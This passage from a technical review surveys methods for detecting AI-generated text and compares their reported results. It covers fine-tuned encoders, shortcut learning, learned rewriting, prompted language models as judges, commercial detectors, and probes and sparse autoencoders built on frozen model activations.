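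p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 768 weights and b is a single number. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run a small batch of labelled texts through the network.
2. Compute the loss, which is −log p for a machine text and −log(1 − p) for a human one. With p = 0.9, the loss is 0.11 if a machine wrote the text and 2.30 if a person did.
3. Work out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

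Nakajima and Mizuno trained each of their detectors this way, with four passes through 3,164 human abstracts and 3,164 rewrites.

Training changes the encoder as well as the classification layer, so the 768 numbers come to reflect whatever separates the labelled texts. They can depend on word order and on combinations of traits. A detector could count a stock phrase as evidence of AI writing only when it opens a paragraph, whereas a formula such as cross entropy gives every token the same weight.

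### Shortcuts

During training, the network can lower its loss by using any difference between the human and machine texts, even one unrelated to authorship. If the machine texts are longer, or cover finance while the human texts cover sport, the network can learn to classify texts by length or topic.

Detectors can use formatting as a shortcut, which is easy to overlook. Processing by publishers and indexers had left the human abstracts that Nakajima and Mizuno collected with plain typography, while the rewrites kept curved quotation marks and long dashes. Converting everything to the plain forms changed 46% of the rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts. Without that step, a detector could have learned to rely more on punctuation than on prose.

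Researchers can remove many such clues. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) deleted openings such as "Certainly!", bullet points and placeholders like "[your name]" from their machine texts. They also matched topics and asked the models for texts of a given length.

Patterns specific to one model are harder to deal with. If a model overuses certain words, those words are real evidence that it wrote a text, so removing them would make its text harder to detect. They become a shortcut only when the detector is applied to another model that doesn't overuse them.

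### Linguistic traits and failed transfer

Xia and colleagues looked for traits that accompany these failures. They had seven language models write counterparts to 12,000 human texts, using six kinds of prompt. The texts were scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. For each combination of model, prompt and genre, they fine-tuned one detector from RoBERTa and another from DeBERTa, then changed one condition at a time.

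Accuracy was nearly perfect when the training and test texts came from the same model, genre and type of prompt. It fell to between 80% and 89% when only the training prompts or only the test prompts included three human-written examples to imitate. Detectors trained on texts from Qwen or Solar models did poorly on Llama's texts. Accuracy fell most when the genre changed, to as low as 57% for detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news.

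For each of 80 linguistic traits, Xia and colleagues measured the gap between human and machine texts in the training data and subtracted the gap in the test data. They then correlated this shift with accuracy. The table gives each encoder's strongest correlation, ignoring sign, and the number of traits whose correlations remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

| What changed | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | Traits remaining, DeBERTa / RoBERTa |
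|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.11, passive voice | 0.12, present tense | 2 / 3 |
| Generator | 0.42, past tense | 0.39, the pronoun "it" | 15 / 28 |
| Genre | 0.30, passive voice | 0.29, passive voice | 0 / 0 |

A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy. For changes of genre, which caused the largest failures, no trait's correlation remained significant after the correction. Some individual settings had much higher correlations. For Llama's product reviews, the number of short sentences correlated with accuracy across prompts at above 0.7. But each such figure is the highest among 80 traits, calculated from only 36 pairs of prompts. If the traits were independent and unrelated to accuracy, the highest correlation would still typically be around 0.4.

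The measure also cancels out transfer failures that are equal in both directions, because the shift from Qwen to Llama is the reverse of the shift from Llama to Qwen. As defined, the correlation can reflect only traits associated with transfer working better in one direction than the other.

None of this establishes that tense or pronouns cause the failures. A model that uses the past tense more may also differ in many other ways, and the detector could be responding to any of them. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this and call for controlled interventions, such as changing only the tense of a text and checking whether the detector's output changes.

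### Training on more generators

Training a detector on text from many models is meant to keep it from learning only one model's habits. MAGE, an early dataset built for this purpose, contains human texts from ten domains and machine texts from 27 models. Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* that a detector fine-tuned on MAGE still struggled when both the model and the domain were new.

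The number of models may matter less than the variety of the texts. In *Learning to Rewrite*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) trained the same detector once on MAGE and once on an equal number of texts from their own collection, which has fewer generators (only four) but covers 21 domains and 200 prompts. They tested both versions on M4, another early benchmark, which includes text from models such as BLOOMZ and Dolly. The AUROC was 0.50 after training on MAGE and 0.66 after training on their own collection. The two collections differ in too many ways to tell which difference helped.

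Nakajima and Mizuno's more recent experiment is less encouraging. Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier model versions caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites, and training on all 11 earlier versions from three companies raised that to only 26.7%. A detector trained on all 23 versions missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of them. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed under 3%. The pooled detector was trained on only about 140 rewrites per version, but when it was trained on every available rewrite, it missed 38%.

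### Embeddings that do not vary with the generator

Another approach is to train the encoder so that machine texts get similar embeddings whichever model wrote them. Mao and colleagues base theirs on a theorem. With high probability, a detector's error on new models and domains is at most the sum of four terms:

- a weighted average of its errors on the training groups
- half the largest distance between human texts from any two training domains
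- half the largest distance between machine texts from any two combinations of model and domain
- a constant, C

One method measures the distance between two groups of embeddings as the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average similarity across them. It adds two such distances to the usual loss, so training pulls the groups together while keeping human and machine texts apart.

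The theorem guarantees less than it appears to. Suppose training places all human texts at one point and all machine texts at another, with no errors. The first three terms are then zero, but a new generator could still produce texts that fall at the human point, and the detector would miss all of them. Only C can account for that error, so treating C as small amounts to assuming that new generators resemble the old ones.

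Mao and colleagues tested the method on 25 pairings of an unseen model with an unseen domain, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 among the five models. The average AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.858 without the two distance terms and 0.840 for the best competing detector. The invariance therefore improved the average by only 0.03. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.632 with a standard deviation of 0.363, so its AUROC must have been below 0.5 on some pairings, where it tended to rate human text as more machine-like than AI text.

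### Learned rewriting

RAIDAR, a detector from 2024, prompts a language model to polish a text and counts the edits. Models tend to change machine-written text less than human-written text, so a low count suggests that a machine wrote it. The number of edits is a hand-crafted feature, and the best threshold for it varies between domains.

Li and colleagues trained the rewriter, Llama-3-8B, to leave machine text alone and edit human text heavily. Training cannot directly optimise the number of edits, so they used the model's cross entropy on the input as a stand-in, lowering it for machine texts and raising it for human ones. They left a text out of the training loss whenever its cross entropy was on the correct side of a threshold, which stopped the model from rewriting everything verbosely.

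For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B directly as a classifier. The table gives AUROCs on held-out texts from the training collection and on M4, which differs in generators, domains and typical text length.

| Detector | Training collection | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct classifier | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Direct classifier, about a quarter of the trained weights | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Untrained rewriter | 0.80 | 0.69 |
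| Trained rewriter | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Trained rewriter, about a quarter of the trained weights | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The classifier's 0.14 reflects a reversed sign, the same failure seen earlier with cross entropy. Learning a feature from labels evidently does not prevent this.

Full training also made the rewriter slightly worse on M4 than it was untrained. Only the version with fewer trained weights improved on both sets. Li and colleagues compared the sizes on M4 itself, so 0.74 is probably a little high.

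Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-to-Distance*, keep the rewriting model fixed and learn a distance between a text and its rewrite. This distance is the difference between the two texts' average log-likelihoods under a scoring model, which they fine-tune to make the difference large for human texts and small for machine texts. The method is close to DetectGPT with a trained scoring model.

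The learned distance had an average AUROC of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 texts in 21 domains, compared with 0.75 for RAIDAR, 0.62 for Binoculars and 0.60 for intrinsic dimension. Its averages ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weaker baselines score close to chance but almost never below 0.5, which suggests that someone chose each score's direction after seeing the test results. If so, the comparison hides any cases where a score pointed the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the best distance depends on which model it is meant to detect, so learning the distance does not remove the dependence on the generator.

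### Adding hand-crafted features to an encoder

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* combines hand-crafted features with those learned by a transformer encoder. Its detector computes 62 hand-crafted features for each text, including readability, word variety and perplexity, and keeps the 30 that are most informative on the training data. A small network weights them and turns them into 128 numbers, which join the encoder's 768 before classification. All the machine-generated texts in the training data came from ChatGPT.

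The features seem to help a little under distribution shift. On M4, adding them raised a BERT detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on human and machine texts) from 79.6% to 81.9%. The paper's DeBERTa version did better, but the paper reports no DeBERTa detector without the features, so the improvement may come more from the encoder than from the features. Removing the readability features, the most useful group, lowered the DeBERTa version's score by 1.65 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 1.04 points between training runs.

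Keeping one threshold for every test has a much larger effect. The table shows what happened to the best DeBERTa version.

| Test texts | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as in training | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Paraphrases, summaries and translations | 18.2% | 91.9% |
| M4 | 18.6% | 90.6% |
| AI Text Detection Pile, a large mixed collection | 44.5% | 88.2% |

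Detection fell by at most 12 points, while the false positive rate rose about seventyfold. The drop in performance came mainly from unfamiliar human writing, which adding more generators would not supply. An encoder's errors are also hard to predict. At its own fixed threshold, a plain RoBERTa detector flagged 52% of M4's human Wikipedia articles and none of its human arXiv abstracts, while BERT flagged 10% of the articles and 42% of the abstracts.

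Generators still mattered. The DeBERTa version caught 99.6% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash but 82.7% of those by the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### Language models as detectors

A general-purpose language model can also be asked who wrote a text, without training it on labelled text for the task. It therefore can't learn the quirks of a labelled training set, although its original training data may well include discussions of how AI writes, or even the test texts.

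In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, each of 15 models judged 1,000 human texts and 1,000 texts by every model, including itself. The table averages the results by release period.

| Detector's period | Human texts flagged | Missed, 2023–early 2024 generators | Missed, 2024–25 generators | Missed, 2026 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 13.0% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
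| 2024–25 | 36.5% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% |
| 2026 | 3.6% | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Results depended far more on the detector than on the generator. The oldest detectors labelled nearly every text as human-written, and the middle group often labelled human writing as AI-generated. The two newer groups missed more texts from 2026 models, but the increase was only six to nine points.

Likelihood scores usually work best when the scoring model is also the generator. Prompted models showed no such pattern. Four of the 15 were significantly better at detecting their own texts than those of other models from the same period, and three were significantly worse. Their judgements apparently depend on more than the probability they assign to the text.

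The newest models do better still. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on documents from 24 public datasets. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts and flagged one of 9,687 human texts as machine-written. Accuracy correlated strongly with general capability (0.94). On a smaller sample, accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

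The datasets are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore also used 200 stories that postdate the detectors' training data, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date before modern AI as proof that a text was human. To check whether its verdicts depended on such dates, they changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. This changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice. The detectors remain weak on lightly edited text, and even Fable 5.2 recognised only 81% of texts in which a model had written or polished a person's ideas.

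### Commercial detectors

Commercial detectors are trained classifiers too. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero as a neural network trained on human text and the output of many models. The companies do not publish their training sets, so outsiders rarely know whether a detector was trained on a given generator's output.

Several groups have measured false positives on text that predates widespread AI writing or has a known human author. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used older web pages as controls, and *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used human texts from RAID. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, included its detector in their comparison.

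| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 97% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 | 71% of non-English texts |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 20% to 94%, by model version |
| *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram and GPTZero | 0 of 200 each | 100%, three recent models |

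The false positive rates are very low, although a detector that makes no errors on 200 texts could still have a rate above 1%. The rates also depend on which labels count as positive. On admissions essays from before ChatGPT, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few "AI" labels from either company's detector. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the "mixed" label also counted and the confidence requirement was looser.

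Detection is less consistent. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewritten abstracts and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, with no clear trend by release date. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. These results need not conflict with the 97% in Desai and colleagues' test, which covers texts written entirely by models, whereas a rewritten abstract begins with a person's ideas. Pangram also flagged far fewer human abstracts than the 1% that Nakajima and Mizuno allowed their own detectors, and a stricter threshold means some AI-generated text is missed.

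Other products do somewhat worse. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reported accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.982 for Pangram, 0.909 for GPTZero and 0.897 for Originality.ai, which also flagged more human text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI-generated, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them human. Nobody knows whether AI wrote those articles, but the disagreement is what one would expect if GPTZero misses more AI-generated text than Pangram does.

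### The cost of retraining

Training a detector takes little computing. Fine-tuning the DeBERTa detector with added features took about two and a half hours on one consumer graphics card. Collecting text from each new model is harder, and contracts can restrict it. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Claude because of Anthropic's conditions on the use of its output.

Adding a new detector for each new model also increases false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, 11.9% of human abstracts were flagged by at least one. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 21%. With thresholds tightened so that the whole set flagged about 1% of human abstracts, the median detection rate was still 99.3%, but the set missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

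Replacing old training data with new can also make a detector miss text from older models. In 41 of 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. People still use old models, and existing text stays in circulation, so each update needs testing on earlier generators as well as on new human writing. To decide when retraining is urgent, Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing a new model's word frequencies with those of earlier models, which requires only a sample of the new model's output.

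Prompting a general-purpose model avoids this maintenance and no longer costs more. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs about $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

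## Detectors built on frozen pre-trained representations

Developers can also leave a pre-trained model unchanged and train only a small classifier on its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for every token at every layer. PHD also uses activations, but reduces them with a fixed formula. Here, the classifier learns from labelled texts which features of the activations matter, although training adjusts far fewer weights than fine-tuning does.

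### What activations contain

A language model computes its token probabilities from its last-layer activations, so those activations contain everything that a likelihood score from that model could use, but the score discards most of it. For a 300-token text, Llama-3.1-8B produces about 39 million activation values (32 layers with 4,096 values per token). The log-likelihood score is an average of just 300 log probabilities.

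PHD depends only on the distances between a text's embeddings, so it stays the same if the whole cloud of embeddings moves to another part of the space. If a generator's texts form clouds with the same shape as those of human texts but in a different place, a classifier that uses position can separate the two, but PHD cannot.

For any one generator, the best possible detector using activations is therefore at least as good as the best one using probabilities alone. It may not generalise better to other generators, because activations also reflect topic, genre and language, which a classifier can use as shortcuts.

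### The projection method

The simplest classifier measures how far a text lies along the direction that leads from human texts to machine texts. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation:

1. Average each training text's activations over its tokens. Suppose this gives (1, 1) and (3, 1) for two human texts, and (4, 5) and (6, 5) for two machine texts.
2. Average each group. The human average is (2, 1) and the machine average is (5, 5).
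3. Subtract the human average from the machine average, which gives (3, 4), and divide by its length, 5. The direction is (0.6, 0.8).
4. Project each text onto this direction. A text at (x, y) scores 0.6x + 0.8y, so the human average scores 2.0 and the machine average 7.0.
5. Put the threshold halfway between, at 4.5.

A new text at (3, 5) scores 5.8, so the detector flags it.

Suppose the first number mostly reflects the topic. The machine texts in training happened to have higher first numbers, so the direction partly measures topic. A human text on an unusual topic, at (7, 1), therefore scores 5.0, and the detector wrongly flags it as machine-generated.

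Logistic regression can avoid this mistake. It fits a direction that separates the individual texts, not just their averages, so it relies less on numbers that vary a lot within each group. If nothing limits the size of its weights, its direction on these four texts approaches (0.24, 0.97), with a threshold of 3.76. The human text at (7, 1) then scores 2.67, below the threshold, and is classified as human.

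Neither direction works for every new generator. If a new generator's texts average (6, −3), they are further from the human average than the original machine texts were, but they score below the human average on both directions (1.2 against 2.0 on the first). The difference between machine and human scores can therefore reverse sign on a learned projection, just as it can with cross entropy.

### Results on held-out generators

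*RepreGuard* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the projection method to Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers paired each machine text with a human one and subtracted their activations at each layer, using the last tenth of the tokens, which have the most context. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences varied most. A text's score is its average projection over all layers and tokens.

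The tests used DetectRL, a benchmark of scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews. Chen and colleagues trained the detector on 512 pairs from one generator and tested it on 1,000 pairs from each of four generators. They label their main results AUROC, but the Binoculars results change with the training generator, so the figures are probably accuracies at the threshold chosen in training. The table averages these figures over the three cases in which the training and test generators differed.

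| Test generator | RepreGuard | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98% | 96% | 83% | 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 99% | 97% | 85% | 82% |
| PaLM | 88% | 96% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Instant | 87% | 60% | 49% | 72% |

RepreGuard's advantage over Binoculars comes from Claude Instant. On the other three generators, Binoculars averaged 97% and RepreGuard 95%.

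Repetition penalties also reduced RepreGuard's score less than Binoculars'. On sampled text from RAID's chat models, the penalty lowered Binoculars' score from 99% to 78% and RepreGuard's only from 98% to 95%. However, on sampled text from base models without the penalty, Binoculars scored 88% and RepreGuard 73%.

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) uses logistic regression to find a direction at each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B. This reduces a text to 32 numbers, one per layer, which a second logistic regression weights. The paper compares three ways of choosing the directions by training on one DetectRL domain and testing on another. The average AUROC was 0.92 for logistic regression, 0.86 for the difference between averages and 0.78 for PCA. In each method's worst pairing of domains, the values were 0.82, 0.72 and 0.51, respectively.

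They also trained SV-Detect on just 500 human texts and GPT-3.5's polished versions of them, taken from another benchmark, MIRAGE, and tested it on DetectRL. Its AUROC was 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.98 for Llama 2, 0.90 for PaLM 2 and 0.88 for Claude. Binoculars again did slightly better on PaLM 2, at 0.93, and far worse on Claude, at 0.55. A large RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same 500 pairs reached 0.81 on PaLM 2 and 0.69 on Claude.

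*Steer-to-Detect* adds the same vector to every token's activations at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B. Training adjusts this vector to push human and machine texts apart, while the network's weights stay fixed. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the shift affects different texts differently, whereas adding the vector at the end of the network would move every text by the same amount and not help separate them. The detector averages the activations of the last quarter of the tokens over the last eight layers, scales the result to length 1 and projects it onto the difference between the human and machine averages.

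The table shows the percentage of machine texts caught at a 1% false positive rate, again on DetectRL. For the two trained detectors, each figure is an average over the three training generators other than the one tested. The IRM score, which compares a chat-tuned model with its base version, needs no training.

| Test generator | Steer-to-Detect | RepreGuard | IRM | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
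| ChatGPT | 100 | 100 | 91 | 91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| PaLM | 93 | 78 | 91 | 91 |
| Claude Instant | 90 | 79 | 69 | 38 |

Steer-to-Detect did best throughout, but its lead over IRM was much smaller than its lead over Binoculars. On PaLM, both likelihood scores beat RepreGuard. All three frozen-representation detectors got their best results on the same benchmark, so these results are not three independent confirmations. The benchmark's four generators all date from 2023 or earlier.

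*Steer-to-Detect* also gives a guarantee on its false positive rate. If the threshold is set on n separate human texts, the true rate differs from the target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + 1/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 texts and δ = 0.05, that margin is 4.4 percentage points, so a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts might flag 5.4%. Reducing the margin to one point takes nearly 19,000 texts. The bound is pessimistic, since the measured rates were between 0.8% and 1.3%. It applies only to human texts from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold.

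### Removing misleading parts of the embedding

Before these detectors appeared, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* that a rich representation can mislead a classifier. They averaged RoBERTa's embeddings over each text and trained a logistic regression on the result, using text from five generators and five domains. Accuracy averaged 79% on a new generator and 66% on a new domain. A detector trained on davinci-003 averaged 90.5% on the other four generators, while one trained on BLOOMz averaged 59%.

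Kuznetsov and colleagues then removed parts of the representation, hoping to leave what all domains and generators share. They tried several methods:

- Switching off attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens, one layer at a time.
- Setting some of the embedding's coordinates to zero. They chose coordinates by checking which removals helped a classifier trained on one domain work on another.
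- Erasing a linguistic property, such as sentence length, tense or the depth of the syntax tree. The erasure moves the average embeddings of, say, present-tense and past-tense sentences to the same point, after which no linear classifier can predict tense better than a constant guess.

Removing attention heads and embedding coordinates worked best, raising average accuracy on unfamiliar text by up to 9% for RoBERTa and 14% for BERT in some setups. Erasing named properties showed that some of them also harmed transfer. The standard technique of removing the directions in which the embeddings vary most made no significant difference.

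In the two-number example, deleting the first number would stop the detector from flagging the human text at (7, 1), since its second number equals the human average. But if another generator's texts averaged (5, 1), they would differ from human texts only in the first number, so deleting it would make them undetectable. The misleading parts of an embedding depend on the generators and domains, and Kuznetsov and colleagues needed labelled texts from at least two domains to choose which coordinates to remove.

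### Sparse autoencoders

A single coordinate of an activation rarely has one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list of features h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from them:

h = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = Vh + c

Here σ usually replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|, which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the features. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of 7λ. It also equals 5 times the third, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours using the third feature alone. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to a single recognisable property of the text.

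The autoencoder needs no texts labelled as human or machine. Labels come in afterwards, when researchers look for features that separate the two.

In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They used COLING, the competition dataset on which style features had done badly. A classifier using all of a layer's sparse features did better than one using the averaged activations, on both familiar text and separate test sets.

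Kuznetsov and colleagues also tested each feature alone with a simple threshold. In layer 16, features 3608 and 4645 worked across most domains and modern generators. They link feature 3608 to needlessly complex writing and feature 4645 to assertive claims. On older models such as Flan and T0, both features did worse than random guessing. Performance was measured by F1 at a threshold, so the cause could be a reversed sign or a misplaced threshold. Either way, the performance of these seemingly universal features depended on the generator.

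Feature 8689 detected the family of models from GPT-3.5 onwards, and another feature detected the BLOOM family, but both were very sensitive to sentence length. A detector relying on either could fail if a new model wrote shorter sentences, so sparse features can be as fragile as hand-crafted ones. Feature 8264, which tracks repetition of the same ideas, detected models from GPT-3.5 onwards almost perfectly, but older models lacked this repetition.

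The verbal descriptions of these features are also uncertain, so a feature can be useful for detection without anyone being sure what it measures. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of such features, associates feature 3608 with mathematical expressions and feature 4645 with words about diabetes.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing the description of each feature. A language model writes the description after seeing texts that activate the feature to different degrees, then uses only that description to predict how strongly other texts will activate it. The detector keeps features for which the predicted and actual rankings of those texts have a correlation of at least 0.7, and a logistic regression assigns each one a weight. An auditor can then see which described features contributed most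 to an accusation that a text is AI-generated.

Dugan and colleagues first planned to explain a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse features from the fine-tuned model reproduced its results, including its failures on unfamiliar text, but features from the original, frozen Gemma generalised better. The table gives AUROCs for detectors trained on COLING, before any filtering by description, with untrained Binoculars for comparison. "Adapted" means the researchers trained the autoencoder further on the frozen model's activations for COLING texts.

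| Detector | COLING, familiar | COLING, final test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Gemma, sparse features | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Frozen Gemma, adapted autoencoder | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | >0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Over 930 style features | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Binoculars | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The fine-tuned model performed best on familiar text but was outperformed on both other sets. At a 5% false positive rate on the final COLING test, it detected 53% of machine texts, compared with 60% for Binoculars and 82% for the unadapted frozen features. Keeping only well-described features lowered the unadapted features' AUROC on that test from 0.94 to 0.88, but barely changed the AUROC with the adapted autoencoder.

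### Representation, labels or easy tests

The comparison on COLING is the best evidence that the representation itself helps. The frozen, fine-tuned and style-feature detectors all used the same labelled texts, so labels alone cannot explain why the frozen features beat the other two on the final test. The fine-tuned detector also started from the same pre-trained network, so part of the benefit must come from leaving that network unchanged.

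However, fine-tuned detectors sometimes generalise better than those built on frozen representations. When Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained detectors on DetectRL and tested them on MIRAGE, a large fine-tuned RoBERTa had an average AUROC of 0.92 and SV-Detect 0.89. SV-Detect did better when they trained on the 500 pairs from MIRAGE and tested on DetectRL. Frozen representations may matter most when training texts are few or narrow in range. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on a mixture of four generators and found that, with 16 training pairs, RepreGuard averaged 90% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa 56%. With 1,024 pairs, RepreGuard averaged 95% and RoBERTa 92%.

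How the classifier uses the activations can matter as much as what they contain. Chen and colleagues found that RepreGuard was no better than chance with activations from GPT-Neo-2.7B. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva confirmed this on the open models in RAID, where RepreGuard caught 4.9% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. SV-Detect, trained on RAID and using the same GPT-Neo model, caught 99.7%, so the activations contained information about whether a text was machine-generated that RepreGuard's PCA had not extracted.

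Switching the frozen model can also make a detector perform much worse. *Steer-to-Detect* reports an average AUROC above 0.99 with Falcon-7B and with the much smaller OPT-2.7B, but 0.77 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.69 with Mistral-7B. Neither size nor release date explains the pattern, so a developer needs labelled validation texts to choose the model. This is another way the detector can become overfitted to the generators that produced those texts.

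SV-Detect's results on RAID also depend heavily on its labelled training examples. It scored 99.7% when trained on text from RAID's own generators, but the results were very different when Vishnyakov and Gaintseva trained it on MIRAGE or DetectRL instead.

| Detector | RAID chat models | RAID base models |
|---|---|---|
| SV-Detect, trained on MIRAGE | 71% | 10% |
| SV-Detect, trained on DetectRL | 65% | 27% |
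| Binoculars | 87% | 59% |

These are detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva attribute the poor results on base models to the two training sets, which contained only text from chat-tuned models. Using a separate direction for each DetectRL domain raised the rates to 79% and 34%, still below those of Binoculars. A learned direction can therefore transfer well between chat models but do worse than a likelihood score on a different kind of generator.

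The comparisons with Binoculars give the trained detectors some advantage even when the generator is new. In DetectRL's cross-generator tests, the human texts used for training and testing come from the same four sources. The trained detectors can therefore learn the characteristics of text from those sources, while Binoculars is not trained on any such examples.

Some of the tests are also easy. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva built a crude detector that counts surface patterns, such as long dashes, "Moreover" and leftover prompt text. When trained and tested on the same kind of text, it had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 on DetectRL and between 0.76 and 0.82 on MIRAGE. SV-Detect scored 0.94 or higher in every case, so it used more than these patterns, but a near-perfect score on DetectRL is less impressive when counting surface patterns already gives about 0.9. Dugan and colleagues found that style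 features alone gave an AUROC of 1.00 on a set of AI-generated peer reviews, so that set can't be used to test whether a richer representation helps.

### Generators newer than the training data

*Steer-to-Detect* includes one test on text much newer than the detector's training data. The detector, which uses Llama-3-8B, was trained on 512 DetectRL pairs and tested on texts from three later benchmarks, whose generators range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

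| Text length in tokens | AUROC | Detected at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.91 | 61% |
| 512 | 0.97 | 79% |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 96% |
| 4,096 | >0.99 | 99% |

On DetectRL's own texts, which average 267 tokens, the same method with Llama-3.1-8B caught 98%. The drop to 61% at a similar length is large, but newer generators may not be the main cause, since one of the later benchmarks is in Chinese and another consists of human texts that a model revised step by step. The AUROC stayed well above 0.5, so the direction learned from 2023 models still scored AI text higher than human text on average, though this may not be true for every generator.

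At a stricter false positive rate of 0.01%, Steer-to-Detect caught 39% of machine-generated texts and RepreGuard caught 14%, on about 42,000 texts from the same three benchmarks.

Updating these detectors for a new model takes little computation. Once the activations are stored, fitting SV-Detect's directions and classifier takes seconds on an ordinary processor, and the network needs no further training. SV-Detect takes about 26 milliseconds to check a text, which is longer than a small fine-tuned encoder (7 milliseconds for RoBERTa-base on the same graphics card) but about half as long as Fast-DetectGPT. As with fine-tuned detectors, the harder part of an update is collecting text from the new generator.
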